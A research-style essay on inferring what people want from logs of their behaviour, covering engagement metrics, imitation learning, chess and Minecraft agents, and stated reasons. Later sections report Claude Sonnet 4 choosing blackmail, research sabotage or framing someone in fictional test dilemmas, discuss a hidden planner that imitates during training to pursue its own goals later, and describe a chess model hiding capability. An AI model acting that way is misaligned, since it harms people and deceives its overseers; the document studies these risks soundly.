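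| Nothing moreish, but interesting for longer ($q = 0.95$, $p = 0$) | 20 items | 20 |

A platform that measures session length can't distinguish the last two rows, although users gain nothing in one and 20 units in the other. If the platform makes its content even slightly more moreish than in the fourth row, users quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the platform can change only moreishness, the setting that maximises time on the platform always leaves the user with zero benefit.

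Engagement is sometimes a useful guide. Suppose that moreish items also tend to be better, so that $v = 2 + p$, with $q$ still at 0.9. As $p$ rises from zero, the benefit climbs from 10 to about 14.7 while sessions lengthen from 10 items to 12. As $p$ rises further, the benefit falls, reaching zero when sessions last nearly 30 items. To use engagement as a guide, the platform would have to know whether longer sessions still raise the benefit, and it can't learn that from session lengths alone. The model also treats the considered side's wishes as the real ones, which is a value assumption that the platform couldn't derive from its data.

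*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) compared real engagement with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 Twitter users in the United States installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm picked for them. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to reply, share, linger or otherwise react. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

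The researchers had registered their main hypotheses and analysis in advance. They measured differences in standard deviations, based on how much ratings of the most recent tweets varied. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24) than the most recent tweets. Twitter's own randomised experiments had shown that this kind of ranking makes people spend more time on the site, yet participants wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than the most recent ones (by 0.18). They slightly preferred the algorithm's selection for tweets of all kinds (by 0.06), so engagement carried some information about what people wanted and was misleading mainly about politics.

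Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the tweets in each user's feed by that user's survey answers. The new feeds were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because the re-ranking removed tweets from the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A version that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided much of this problem, but that rule came from the researchers' view of a good feed, not from users' behaviour or survey answers.

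The survey shows that engagement and stated wishes differ, but it can't show which is closer to what people want. Participants may have given answers that reflected well on them. They were also younger than the average Twitter user and more likely to be Democrats, and the re-ranking used only about twenty tweets per person. Still, given the difference the survey found, a developer who wants to use time spent as a measure of what people want needs to justify that choice.

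### Long plans in short logs

Even people who act on their considered wishes can appear to want something else if the log covers too short a period. Steinhardt and Evans, two AI researchers, imagine a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could reach 100%, but a few small errors about how the plan works would bring it below 99%. Choosing the model with the higher prediction score would then mean choosing the one that is wrong about what the person wants.

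In a simulation, Steinhardt and Evans gave a learner the record of Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task and puts it off until the last one. The learner assumed that she acts rationally apart from random noise. After six days of watching her relax, it was very confident that she didn't care about the work, so a log that ended there would have led it to the wrong conclusion. When she finished the task on day nine, the learner returned to roughly its starting estimate, because it now explained the whole sequence as noise. A learner that allowed for procrastination never became confident that she didn't care.

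Most available data consists of short snapshots of many people, since few companies follow one person for months. Snapshots make it hard to distinguish people with different goals from people at different stages of the same plan. For example, a clerk at a refund desk might spend weeks noting which courier delivered each broken kettle, to persuade the manager to change couriers. In one week's log this looks like a pointless habit, and an agent trained on that log might learn to take the notes but never send them to anyone. Longer records have gaps too. A browser history may show a student reading course notes every evening, but not the exam or the job that followed.

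### Options the person did not have

A choice says something about a person's wishes only in comparison with what else they could have done. The set of available options is the choice set, and a learner can be wrong about it. Suppose the shop's managers don't work at weekends, so clerks can't escalate then, but the log doesn't show this. On weekdays a clerk receives 100 doubtful requests, escalates 60 and refuses 40. At weekends the clerk receives another 100 and refuses them all. Under noisy rationality, with $\beta$ again measuring how reliably the clerk picks the better option, the weekday entries give

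$$\beta\,[Q(\text{escalate}) - Q(\text{refuse})] = \ln\tfrac{60}{40} \approx 0.41.$$

A learner that thinks the escalate button always worked will combine all 200 entries and get

$$\beta\,[Q(\text{escalate}) - Q(\text{refuse})] = \ln\tfrac{60}{140} \approx -0.85.$$

The clerk prefers to escalate doubtful requests, but the learner infers the opposite. A system that pursues the inferred goal will refuse these requests all week. Ten times as much data in the same proportions leads to the same inference.

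*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) classifies errors of this kind and finds that some make the inferred reward worse, while others neither help nor harm on average. One harmless case follows from the formula for noisy rationality, in which the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options doesn't depend on what else is available. If clerks can also offer a voucher, but the learner's model doesn't include vouchers and it drops those entries, it still compares the remaining options correctly. Assuming that people had options they lacked is more dangerous. Such options are common in workplaces, because permissions and staffing limit what a person can do without changing the buttons on the screen.

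### Whose wishes does a role's log express?

A log of somebody doing a job reflects what other people wanted from them and what they were paid to do, as well as what they wanted themselves. Suppose the shop pays the clerk under pressure to close cases £1 for each one. Refusing a doubtful claim takes two minutes and escalating it takes ten, so the clerk can earn £30 an hour by refusing or £6 by escalating. A clerk who needs the money will refuse. The customer wants a fair hearing, and the employer presumably wants low costs without losing honest customers.

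Inverse reinforcement learning would correctly infer that the clerk prefers refusing. An AI system that takes over the job continues the quick refusals, even though it earns no wages and so lacks the clerk's reason for them. Nobody can tell from the log, either, whether the employer designed the pay scheme badly or designed it to discourage claims. In the second case the refusals do express the employer's intent, but the employer is unlikely to write that intent down.

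Attitudes to risk can differ within a role as well. Muni, Derman and colleagues point out in *What Matters when Modeling Human Behavior using Imitation Learning?* that standard methods assume experts try to get the best result on average, whereas people also care about risk and are influenced by past experience. A shop that handles thousands of claims can absorb the loss from one wrongly approved laptop, but the clerk who approved it could lose their job. The clerk therefore has good reason to be cautious, even though this may be expensive for the shop.

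People can also bring their own standards to a job. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) considers someone who privately follows a stricter confidentiality rule than her institution requires. An agent working for her has to follow one rule or the other, and she may not realise she had a choice until she looks at what the agent did. A log of her own work would record behaviour that fits the stricter rule, but not that the rule was hers rather than the institution's.

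Researchers who study workplaces distinguish work as the manual prescribes it from work as people actually do it. Unions exploit the difference in a work-to-rule, where employees greatly slow the work by following every written rule. In 2008 Ross Koppel and colleagues described hospitals where nurses had to scan a barcode on the patient's wristband before giving a drug. Some nurses had stuck copies of the barcodes to carts or doorframes and scanned those instead, so the computer's log showed completed safety checks that had never taken place.

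A workaround can serve a shop's purpose better than its software does. Suppose the refund software rejects any claim after 30 days, even when a manager has approved it, so clerks type in a later delivery date to get approved refunds through. A learner that sees only the screen may learn to change the date whenever the software blocks a refund. It will then pay claims that the software had correctly blocked.

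Recording can change the behaviour it is meant to capture. Hospital staff, for example, clean their hands more often when they can see an auditor, and Meta's employees knew that the company was tracking them. A clerk who knows about the recording might stop changing delivery dates and tell customers that nothing can be done, which would bring the log closer to the manual. Whether that makes the log better training data depends on whether following the manual is a better way to treat customers than changing the dates.

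### Aiming at the norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that this whole search for somebody's preferences has the wrong target. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People construct their preferences from values and reasons, such as fairness or a promise. The preferences are evidence of those reasons but not the foundation.
2. Preferences change over time and with context, and they can be incomplete. People also adapt them to bad circumstances, including oppressive ones.
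3. An instruction to satisfy a person's preferences therefore often fails to settle what a system should do, and sometimes settles it badly.
4. When people take on a role, others judge them by the standards of that role. AI systems should meet the standards that suit their own roles, and the people affected should negotiate what those standards are.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already train chatbots to meet standards, without describing it that way. Many chatbots train on people's comparisons of two answers, but these people are usually applying a standard they were given, such as which answer is more helpful or truthful, rather than saying which they would enjoy. For a general assistant, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest standards such as admitting uncertainty about what the user wants, leaving hard personal choices to the user and refusing to harm others.

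The proposal handles the case of the clerk who refuses claims to earn more well. A good refund clerk pays valid claims, explains refusals and passes on cases beyond their authority. The bonus isn't part of that description, so a system that aims at the role's standards has no reason to copy the behaviour the bonus encourages. The weekend refusals and altered delivery dates become evidence about working conditions, to be checked against the standard.

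Someone has to set the standard, and people disagree about what it should be. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that moving from morality to norms in general may make disagreement worse, because people differ on which social and legal norms apply and which kind should take priority when they conflict. A shop and its customers may agree that refunds should be fair but disagree about who has to prove that a kettle arrived broken.

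Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect this worry and offer several replies. Developers could use the norms that people would agree to, without negotiating each time. Where a system hardly affects outsiders, each party can run its own. And people should find it easier to agree on some principles than on a single scale for ranking every outcome. The last reply is convincing when the alternative is adding up everybody's preferences. The first is weaker, because somebody must still judge what the parties would have agreed to, and at the refund desk that will probably be the shop.

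Existing norms can also be unjust. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) warns that they may encode exclusion, domination or harm, so the fact that people behave a certain way is not enough reason to build a system that does the same. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that many norms are oppressive, which is partly why they want people to negotiate standards instead of adopting current practice. Negotiated standards are harder to infer from a log. If clerks have always asked customers with foreign names for extra proof, the log will contain a very regular norm, and we need a standard from outside the log to judge that the shop should drop it.

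Standards also change after recording ends. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that in training on people's comparisons, developers set the signal when they collect the data, and it doesn't update once the system is in use. Similarly, a new consumer law can immediately change what a good refund clerk does, but the log still contains only decisions made under the old law.

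## When is copying people good enough?

A shop may only need a system that handles refund requests about as well as a decent clerk would, even if it doesn't understand everything the clerk is trying to do. Copying a decent clerk is often the cheapest way to get such a system.

The best argument for learning from records is that they show a learner what success looks like. In the video game Minecraft, a player gets wood by facing a tree and attacking it for 60 consecutive steps. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) points out that a program that chose at random whether to attack at each step would manage this with probability $(1/2)^{60}$, or about one in a billion billion. Reinforcement learning has no reward to learn from until the first success, whereas any recording of a person playing the game contains many successes. A survey, *Imitation Learning in the Deep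 Learning Era* (2025), adds that imitation usually trains faster and more cheaply than reinforcement learning, and that a program trained to imitate a slow demonstrator can handle problems too large for the demonstrator to work through.

Copying is most likely to work under four conditions:

- **Broad coverage.** The log includes the kinds of situation that the learner will meet. A shop that sells the same 200 products all year is better placed than one that changes its stock every month.
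- **Recorded inputs.** The learner sees what the demonstrator responded to. A clerk who decides from the screen alone is much easier to copy than one who also takes phone calls.
- **Recoverable errors.** A customer can appeal against a wrong refusal. A robot's mistake is often worse, since it can damage an object or, as Gao and colleagues note, leave the robot unable to continue with its plan.
- **Good demonstrators.** Most of the log shows people doing the job well.

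*Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2026) illustrates how much the last condition matters. On a sweeping task, plain cloning succeeded 53.3% of the time when experts supplied 22.7% of the training examples, and 94.7% of the time when they supplied 84.3%. On a box-closing task, success rose from 50.0% to 87.3% as the experts' share rose from 32.9% to 68.4%, but a higher share brought no further gain.

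### Predicting chess moves

Online chess meets these conditions unusually well. Both players see the whole board, the website stores every position and move, and each player has a rating that measures skill. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) used such games to build Maia, which predicts the move a person will play instead of looking for the best one. They trained nine networks, each on 12 million games between players of similar rating. Each network did best on players near the level it had learned from, matching 51% to 53% of their moves. The strongest chess programs they tried matched at most 46%.

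Showing the network the last few moves raised its accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Adding tree search, in which a program works through possible continuations, lowered it by 5 to 10 points, although search makes chess programs strong.

Maia's successors use the same approach. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Maia-3 matched 57.1% of human moves in a test with 884,049 positions, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2. Stronger players seem to be easier to predict. In a separate test, *Matilda* (2026) found that Maia-3 matched 52.1% of moves by players rated 900 to 1200 and 61.2% by players rated 2500 to 2800. These scores may be closer to the achievable maximum than they look, because many positions have several reasonable moves and the same person might play a different one on another day.

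The later Maia chess models need only the two players' ratings as instruction. They need no reward signal because their only task is to predict human moves. A model can reproduce a weak player's blunders without any information that the player wanted to avoid them.

### Learning to act from video

Most recordings of people using computers are videos that don't include the keys they pressed. Baker and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, found a way round this in 2022:

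1. Contractors played Minecraft for 1,962 hours while software logged their keystrokes and mouse movements.
2. A model learned from these logs to work out each action from the video before and after it. This is much easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the result of the action is already on the screen.
3. The model labelled about 70,000 hours of online video with the actions it inferred. On test recordings it got 90.6% of keypresses right.
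4. A policy trained by behavioural cloning on the labelled video, predicting each action from the past alone.

The resulting clone could chop down trees, swim and hunt, but it was slow. It made 0.19 crafting tables an hour, while the contractors made 5.44. Further cloning on recordings of people building a house got it as far as stone tools. For harder items the researchers turned to reinforcement learning, with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. They began with a clone that had received extra training on videos of the early game, and compared the result with people who had the same goal:

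| Item obtained | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

The recordings supplied most of the basic skills in this system, and reinforcement learning without the clone earned almost no reward. But the researchers had no way to direct the clone on its own to a particular task, and they had to supply the goal by writing down the sequence of items that led to the pickaxe.

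Later developers applied the method to ordinary software. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) extracted 1.52 million actions from 39,000 YouTube videos. Extra training on these actions raised an existing model's success rate on OSWorld-Verified, a standard set of computer tasks, from 9.3% to 15.8%.

Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes a much larger effort. The company trained a labelling model on 40,000 hours of contractors' recordings, used it to label an 11-million-hour collection of screen video, and trained a second model, FDM-1, on part of the labelled video. After further training on less than an hour of driving data, FDM-1 steered a car around a block in San Francisco with the arrow keys. In the company's own tests, training on the automatic labels produced better mouse control than training on the contractors' recordings, but worse typing.

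These results suggest that workplace logs like Meta's could help train a labelling model, even if they are too small to train an agent directly. In Baker and colleagues' tests, about 100 hours of logged play were enough to train a useful one. But a developer would need continuous video alongside the keystrokes, and Meta took only occasional snapshots.

### Robots trained on human activity

Generalist AI trained the base version of its robot model GEN-1 on recordings from cheap devices that people wore while doing millions of activities, and used no robot data. According to Remix Reality's *GEN-1 Foundation Model Boosts Robot Reliability and Speed* (2026), the training data exceeded 500,000 hours, and the finished model succeeded up to 99% of the time on some tasks.

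This took about an hour of robot data for each task, plus reinforcement learning and human guidance. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports that the company acknowledged that not every task reaches the level needed for production.

A newer version, GEN-1.5, can attempt a task after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. eWeek's *Watch Once, Learn Fast* reports an average success rate of 59% on ten simple tasks, and 83% after brief training on five minutes of data. That is very little teaching for a new task, although it depends on the enormous amount of human activity in the earlier training.

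Robots that make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes also needed more than demonstrations. *π*0.6* (2025) combined DAgger-style human corrections with reinforcement learning from the robot's own attempts. This more than doubled the work done per hour on some of the harder tasks and roughly halved the number of failures. Ai2, a research institute, wrote in 2026 that most robots still could not dependably load a dishwasher or prepare test tubes for hours.

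### How can a copy outperform the people it copies?

A clone of several people can do better than any of them if their mistakes cancel out. Suppose three clerks share the refund work equally, and each has a fixed habit, approve or refuse, for every kind of request. Each clerk's habits are right for 70% of kinds, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever all three clerks are right or exactly two are:

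$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

A clone that approves and refuses in the same proportions as the log is right 70% of the time, the same as each clerk. A clone that always takes the more common action follows the majority, so it is right 78.4% of the time. With eleven such clerks, the clone that follows the majority would be right about 92% of the time.

A majority vote doesn't correct errors that all the clerks share. Suppose all three clerks misread the same rule and so get the same 20% of requests wrong. If each is right 70% of the time overall, each must be right on 87.5% of the remaining requests. If their other mistakes are independent, the majority is right 76.6% of the time, and adding more clerks like these can't raise that above 80%. If they share all their mistakes, the majority does no better than one clerk. A bonus that leads every clerk to refuse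 doubtful claims produces shared errors of this kind.

A system that learns from people's actions needs some model of their mistakes to do better than they do. Following the majority is a crude model, which assumes that the rarer action is always wrong. This works for misclicks, but not when someone refuses a request because of a phone call that the log doesn't record.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use "transcendence" to mean that a model outperforms everyone whose behaviour it learned from. They prove that, if every expert is equally likely to have handled each case, a perfect clone cannot do this by reproducing the experts' mixture of actions, because its average result equals the average of theirs. To outperform them all, the clone has to act at a low temperature, which makes it favour the actions to which it assigns the highest probability.

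To test whether a model can outplay the people it copies, researchers trained three chess models on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data contained the moves as text, but not the board or the rules. At a temperature close to zero, the 1000 and 1300 models played at a rating of around 1500, but the 1500 model didn't surpass the strongest players in its data.

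The improvement came from a small number of positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This makes sense if weak players often play reasonably until they make one blunder, and different players blunder in different positions.

Zhang and colleagues say the data must be diverse for this to work. Moves in common positions varied most in the games of players rated up to 1000 and least in the set that went up to 1500. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that a 1500-rated player differs from a 2000-rated one in more than random slips. That is plausible, but it rests on three sets of games, and moves can vary without the mistakes being independent. *Maia-2* (2024) offers some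 support, because it found that people's worse moves are more random and harder to predict. But the original Maia predicted even blunders better than chess programs did, so players must share some bad habits.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues used 100 simulated experts, which let them control the mistakes directly. Each expert had the right answer for only 20% of a set of invented facts, and their errors were independent. A model trained on what the experts wrote answered more than 80% of questions correctly at low temperature. This was possible because each question had many wrong answers. About 20 experts gave the true answer, while the other 80 were spread across different false ones, so the true answer was usually the most common. If there were only two possible answers, the majority of 100 experts who were each right 20% of the time would be wrong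 almost every time.

Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions, but a model can still outperform them if people mostly do the work they are good at. Suppose laptops and clothes each make up half of a shop's refund requests. One clerk handles 90% of the laptops and is right about 95% of them, but would be right about only 60% of the clothes. A second clerk is the reverse. Each would be right 77.5% of the time across all requests, while a clone that simply reproduces the log is right in

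$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.60 = 91.5\%$$

of cases. This needs no low temperature, but it does need the better clerk to have handled more of the relevant requests. If the shop assigns requests at random, the clone goes back to 77.5%.

Abreu and colleagues also describe the possibility that a model might combine facts that no single expert knew all of. But Zhang and colleagues stress that the chess result shows only the removal of errors and gives no evidence of solutions that a human expert couldn't devise.

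### Would a very good imitator be dangerous?

Some researchers also favour imitation because they think it is safer than training a system to pursue a goal. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even very advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would allow everyone to die if they had it. A system that took control and let everyone die would be a terrible imitation of a person, and training discourages bad imitation. They are much more worried about reinforcement learning agents that plan over long periods, because developers train them to be as competent as possible.

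Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) gives a reason to doubt that copying people is safe. People plan, so a model that predicts their decisions well should learn to plan in a similar way. It probably won't learn exactly the same process, and a slight difference could give it dangerous aims. For example, a person might look only a certain distance ahead, or want only so much of something, and the model might not learn that limit. For a planner without such limits, money and power could be useful for almost any purpose. Krueger was very unsure how much this matters. He suggested that small errors might be harmless, and that developers could restrict training to models that can't plan.

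Some evidence suggests that copying a planner can produce planning. The chess program Leela's neural network is trained partly to predict the moves that a tree search selects, and Monroe and colleagues cite research that found signs of learned planning in one of these networks. It's unclear whether copying people can also produce planning. Adding search to Maia, which predicts human moves, made its predictions worse, but this doesn't settle the question because human players probably don't plan the way a search program does.

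Cohen and Hutter reply that an imitator would probably learn to plan like a person, because the log is full of people making ordinary, limited efforts. A model that acts like a person in most situations but like an unlimited planner in a few is more complicated than one that acts like a person throughout, and it fits the log no better. If a small change would turn the wrong model into the right one, training will probably make that change.

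Cohen and Hutter also answer five other arguments. In one, a planner hidden inside the model imitates people during training so that it can pursue its own goals later. They respond that the hidden planner would add nothing to the predictions, since some other part of the model would have to work out what a person would do. Training would therefore tend to replace the planner with something more useful. They acknowledge that this argument is not conclusive and depends partly on how the network is built.

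The reply to Krueger is convincing when the log is broad. People in such a log pass up many chances to grab more money or power, so a planner without limits would predict their behaviour badly. The reply is weaker for a narrow log. If every recorded task takes a day, a policy that plans a week ahead and one that plans ten years ahead may choose the same clicks, and one with no limit on how far ahead it plans could be simpler than either. A model trained only on a narrow log would know little about how to do serious harm, so the more worrying case is a model that already has broad knowledge and then learns a job from a narrow log.

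Cohen and Hutter's main argument also relies on the fact that nobody has ever taken control of humanity, but people may have lacked the opportunity as much as the desire. No person has been able to run as a million fast copies, so no log contains examples of what people do in that position. Their other premise, that very few people would accept extinction, is more convincing. It doesn't rule out lesser harms, though, since an excellent imitation of a dishonest clerk would steal from the shop.

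Even a model that imitates people faithfully may be capable of more than its behaviour suggests. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender et al., 2026) studies positions where the chess model Maia-2 blunders when imitating weak players but finds the best move when imitating strong ones. Simple classifiers could read 172 chess concepts from the model's internal activity with about 96% accuracy, whichever level it was imitating. Retraining only the final layer, which turns that activity into moves, raised the share of best moves at the lowest skill settings from 14.4% to 82.8%.

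This means that a developer can't judge how capable a model is from how well it imitates a novice, and that a little further training can change its behaviour a great deal. It doesn't show that Maia-2 has hidden goals. The same network had learned from strong players, and the researchers had to retrain part of it to bring out the better moves.

Further training also limits where Cohen and Hutter's conclusion applies, because their argument covers only systems trained solely to resemble people. GEN-1, π*0.6 and the diamond-seeking Minecraft agent were all trained first on human demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards results whether or not a person would have got them that way. After reinforcement learning, the Minecraft agent made iron pickaxes more reliably than the people it was compared with, so it was no longer just imitating them.

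## What can be added to the records to make intent clearer?

The refund clerk's log doesn't give the reason for any click, so the simplest addition is to ask the clerk for reasons and record those too. Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, worked out how to train on such a record. Each entry contains what the demonstrator observed, what they were thinking, in words, and what they did. One part of the network learns to write the thought, and another learns to choose an action given that thought. Training minimises

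$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\alpha \log \pi_u(h_t \mid m, o_{1:t}, h_{1:t-1}) + \log \pi_l(a_t \mid m, o_{1:t}, h_t)\Big]$$

Here $m$ is the instruction for the task, and $o_t$, $h_t$ and $a_t$ are the observation, thought and action at step $t$. The number $\alpha$ sets how much the thoughts count compared with the actions.

"Thought Cloning" trained an agent on demonstrations that paired actions with written thoughts. It tested the agent in BabyAI, a simulated maze of nine rooms where the agent follows instructions such as fetching a particular box. With a million demonstrations, the agent learned faster than one trained by behavioural cloning and succeeded more often by the end. Its lead grew as the test tasks became less like the training tasks. A nearly identical network trained only on the actions did substantially worse, so the network's larger size doesn't explain the result.

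These thoughts, however, came from a hand-written program that solved each maze, not from a person. Hu and Clune translated the program's internal state into sentences such as "open red door to explore". Apart from some noise that they added on purpose, every thought was the true reason for the action. The experiment therefore shows how much reasons help when they are accurate.

### Demonstrations with and without reasons

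*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent comparison, which Anthropic ran on its own models. In fictional dilemmas where Claude Sonnet 4 could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime, it did so 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant behaved well in very similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15%. The researchers then generated new transcripts with extra instructions that made the assistant discuss its ethics and values, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant again behaved well in every transcript, but training on the new ones reduced the rate to about 3%.

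In a third set of transcripts, the user, rather than the assistant, faced a dilemma, and the assistant gave advice. This set brought the rate down to about 1%, doing as well as a set 28 times its size in which the assistant faced the dilemmas. In the last step of making the smaller set, a model rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

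This is good evidence that reasons can carry over to new situations when good behaviour alone doesn't. But Anthropic already had the reasons because it wrote the constitution. A shop with only a log has to ask the clerk for the reasons or have a model guess them.

In *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a model to guess the reasoning behind people's recorded actions. They recorded people doing 22,625 tasks on their own computers. An agent trained only on the screens and actions completed 4.4% of the tasks in the OSWorld test. They then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write detailed reasoning for each step and mark the steps that looked like mistakes, so that training could skip them. Their best agent completed 45.0% of tasks on a revised version of the test. They had also changed the mix of training data and how the agent saw earlier screens, so the added reasoning explains only part of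 the improvement.

ByteDance abandoned a pilot that added reasons to recorded actions afterwards. According to its *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), the method "proved ineffective" because nobody could reconstruct what the person had been thinking. The company instead asked people to think aloud while they worked, and used software to match their speech to their clicks. It recruited novices as well as experts, to capture how people work out a task they don't know.

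These results are compatible if the two groups needed different things from the reasons. An invented reason can help an agent operate a menu, since it only has to explain what the click achieves, but it is much less useful for finding out what the clerk wanted. Suppose the clerk approved a refund because of a phone call that the log doesn't record. A model given a kettle, a delivery date twelve days ago and a click on "approve" will probably write that the request fell within the 30-day window. This fluent but false reason is arguably worse than a blank, because a developer can at least see that a blank entry has no reason. Commentary on videos is closer to the person's own account, but the labelling instructions in *VideoAgentTrek* tell the model to treat speech as "a weak hint for why" and to rely on the pictures if the two conflict. That works for identifying a click, but pictures seldom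 show why the person made it.

Flawed explanations can also do harm in training. In a simulation in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), a model trained directly on them got stuck at 12.8% on hard problems, because training reinforced their shared errors. The remedy was to use the explanations only to help find solutions, then train on the solutions that were correct. This requires a way to check the answer, which a refund desk may not have.

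Even correct reasons may not give their full benefit unless the system also reasons while it works. *R^3* (2026) added examples with written reasoning to a robot's imitation training. The robot then did better on several unfamiliar tasks even when it acted without reasoning, and better still when it could reason in words before acting. That reasoning takes time on every task.

### Do people know their own reasons?

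Adding people's stated reasons to the records assumes that they know why they acted. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) gives grounds to doubt this. In one study it describes, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

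In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Some pairs were meant to prompt a later answer, such as "ocean" and "moon" for the detergent Tide. The prompts raised the share of students who gave the expected answers from 10% to 20% on average. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers, instead saying things like "My mother uses Tide".

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour much as an outsider would, by picking a plausible cause. These explanations are right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. A clerk who says "it was outside the 30-day window" may well be right, but would probably say the same if the real cause had been tiredness or the customer's surname. The log would then record the shop's official reason for decisions that had other causes.

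Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that some participants in their stocking study may have denied the influence of position to avoid looking silly, and that the causes they tested may not have been the most important ones. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the study concerns what caused a decision, and doesn't show that people are wrong about the process of deciding. People may therefore still be able to report accurately how they decided, but that doesn't much help a developer, who needs to know what caused the decision.

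*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) argues that people can report whatever they are paying attention to during a task. If somebody asks them later why they did something, they may have forgotten the reason or never attended to it, and then they have to guess. Most of the studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed used these later questions. When people state a rule during a task, they usually act on it. In one card-sorting experiment, they put the card where they had said they would in all but 11 of 34,408 trials. This doesn't prove that the stated rule caused the action, but a developer could reasonably use the rule to predict the next action. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) also found that reports made during a decision revealed more of its steps than reports made afterwards.

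ByteDance probably chose the better method, but it also has gaps. Ericsson and Simon note that people stop reporting steps that have become automatic with practice, which fits the surgeons who left out most of their decisions when teaching. People also tend to fall silent when a task gets hard. An expert clerk may therefore say least about difficult claims, where the reasons would be most useful. Asking the clerk to justify every click can change how they do the task, because they have to report things they wouldn't normally attend to.

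Think-aloud studies used to be hard to scale because researchers had to transcribe and classify the speech by hand. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, automated both steps and studied 640 people playing an arithmetic game. But people still can't think aloud while talking to someone else, as a clerk does on the phone to a customer.

### Teaching on purpose

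People behave differently when they are trying to teach. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game in which a person and a machine both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if nobody were learning from them. In the game, the person can do better by giving up a little reward to teach the machine what the reward is.

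One of their examples involves making paper clips and staples. The person first makes two paper clips, two staples or one of each. The machine then makes 90 paper clips, 90 staples or 50 of each. The value of a paper clip and the value of a staple add up to 1, and the machine starts out thinking every split is equally likely. Suppose a staple is really worth 0.51 and a paper clip 0.49:

- If the person ignores the machine, they make two staples, worth 1.02. The machine infers that staples are worth more, probably a lot more, and makes 90 of them. The total is $92 \times 0.51$, or about 46.9.
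- If the person makes one of each, worth 1.00, the machine can infer that the two are worth about the same. It makes 50 of each, and the total is 51.

The person gives up 0.02 at the start and gains about 4 overall. Good teachers often do this. For example, a clerk training a new colleague would pick out instructive claims instead of waiting for them to come in. Meta's recordings of ordinary work would contain little teaching of this kind, because the employees were trying to get their work done.

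The learner has to distinguish entries made to teach it from ordinary work. Suppose a clerk demonstrates ten laptop claims, five genuine and five fraudulent, to show the difference. A learner that treats these as ordinary work will estimate that half of all laptop claims are fraudulent. The clerk also has to guess what the learner has already learned, and take time away from customers to teach it.

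### What can one question settle?

A clerk who refuses every claim after day 30 may only be following the rule, or she may think that most late claims are false and would refuse them even if the shop extended the window to 60 days. While the 30-day rule lasts, both readings predict the same refusals. After $n$ refusals, the evidence for one over the other is

$$\frac{P(n \text{ refusals} \mid \text{follows the rule})}{P(n \text{ refusals} \mid \text{distrusts late claims})} = \frac{1^n}{1^n} = 1.$$

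Ten thousand more entries would leave the odds where they started. The manager could instead ask her, "If the window were 60 days, would you approve an ordinary claim on day 45?" Say that a clerk who only follows the rule would answer yes 90% of the time, and one who distrusts late claims would answer yes 20% of the time. If the two readings start out equally likely, the answers change the odds as follows:

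$$P(\text{follows the rule} \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.2} \approx 82\%, \qquad P(\text{follows the rule} \mid \text{no}) = \frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.8} \approx 11\%.$$

A system that acts on the more likely reading would pick the wrong one 50% of the time without the question and 15% of the time with it.

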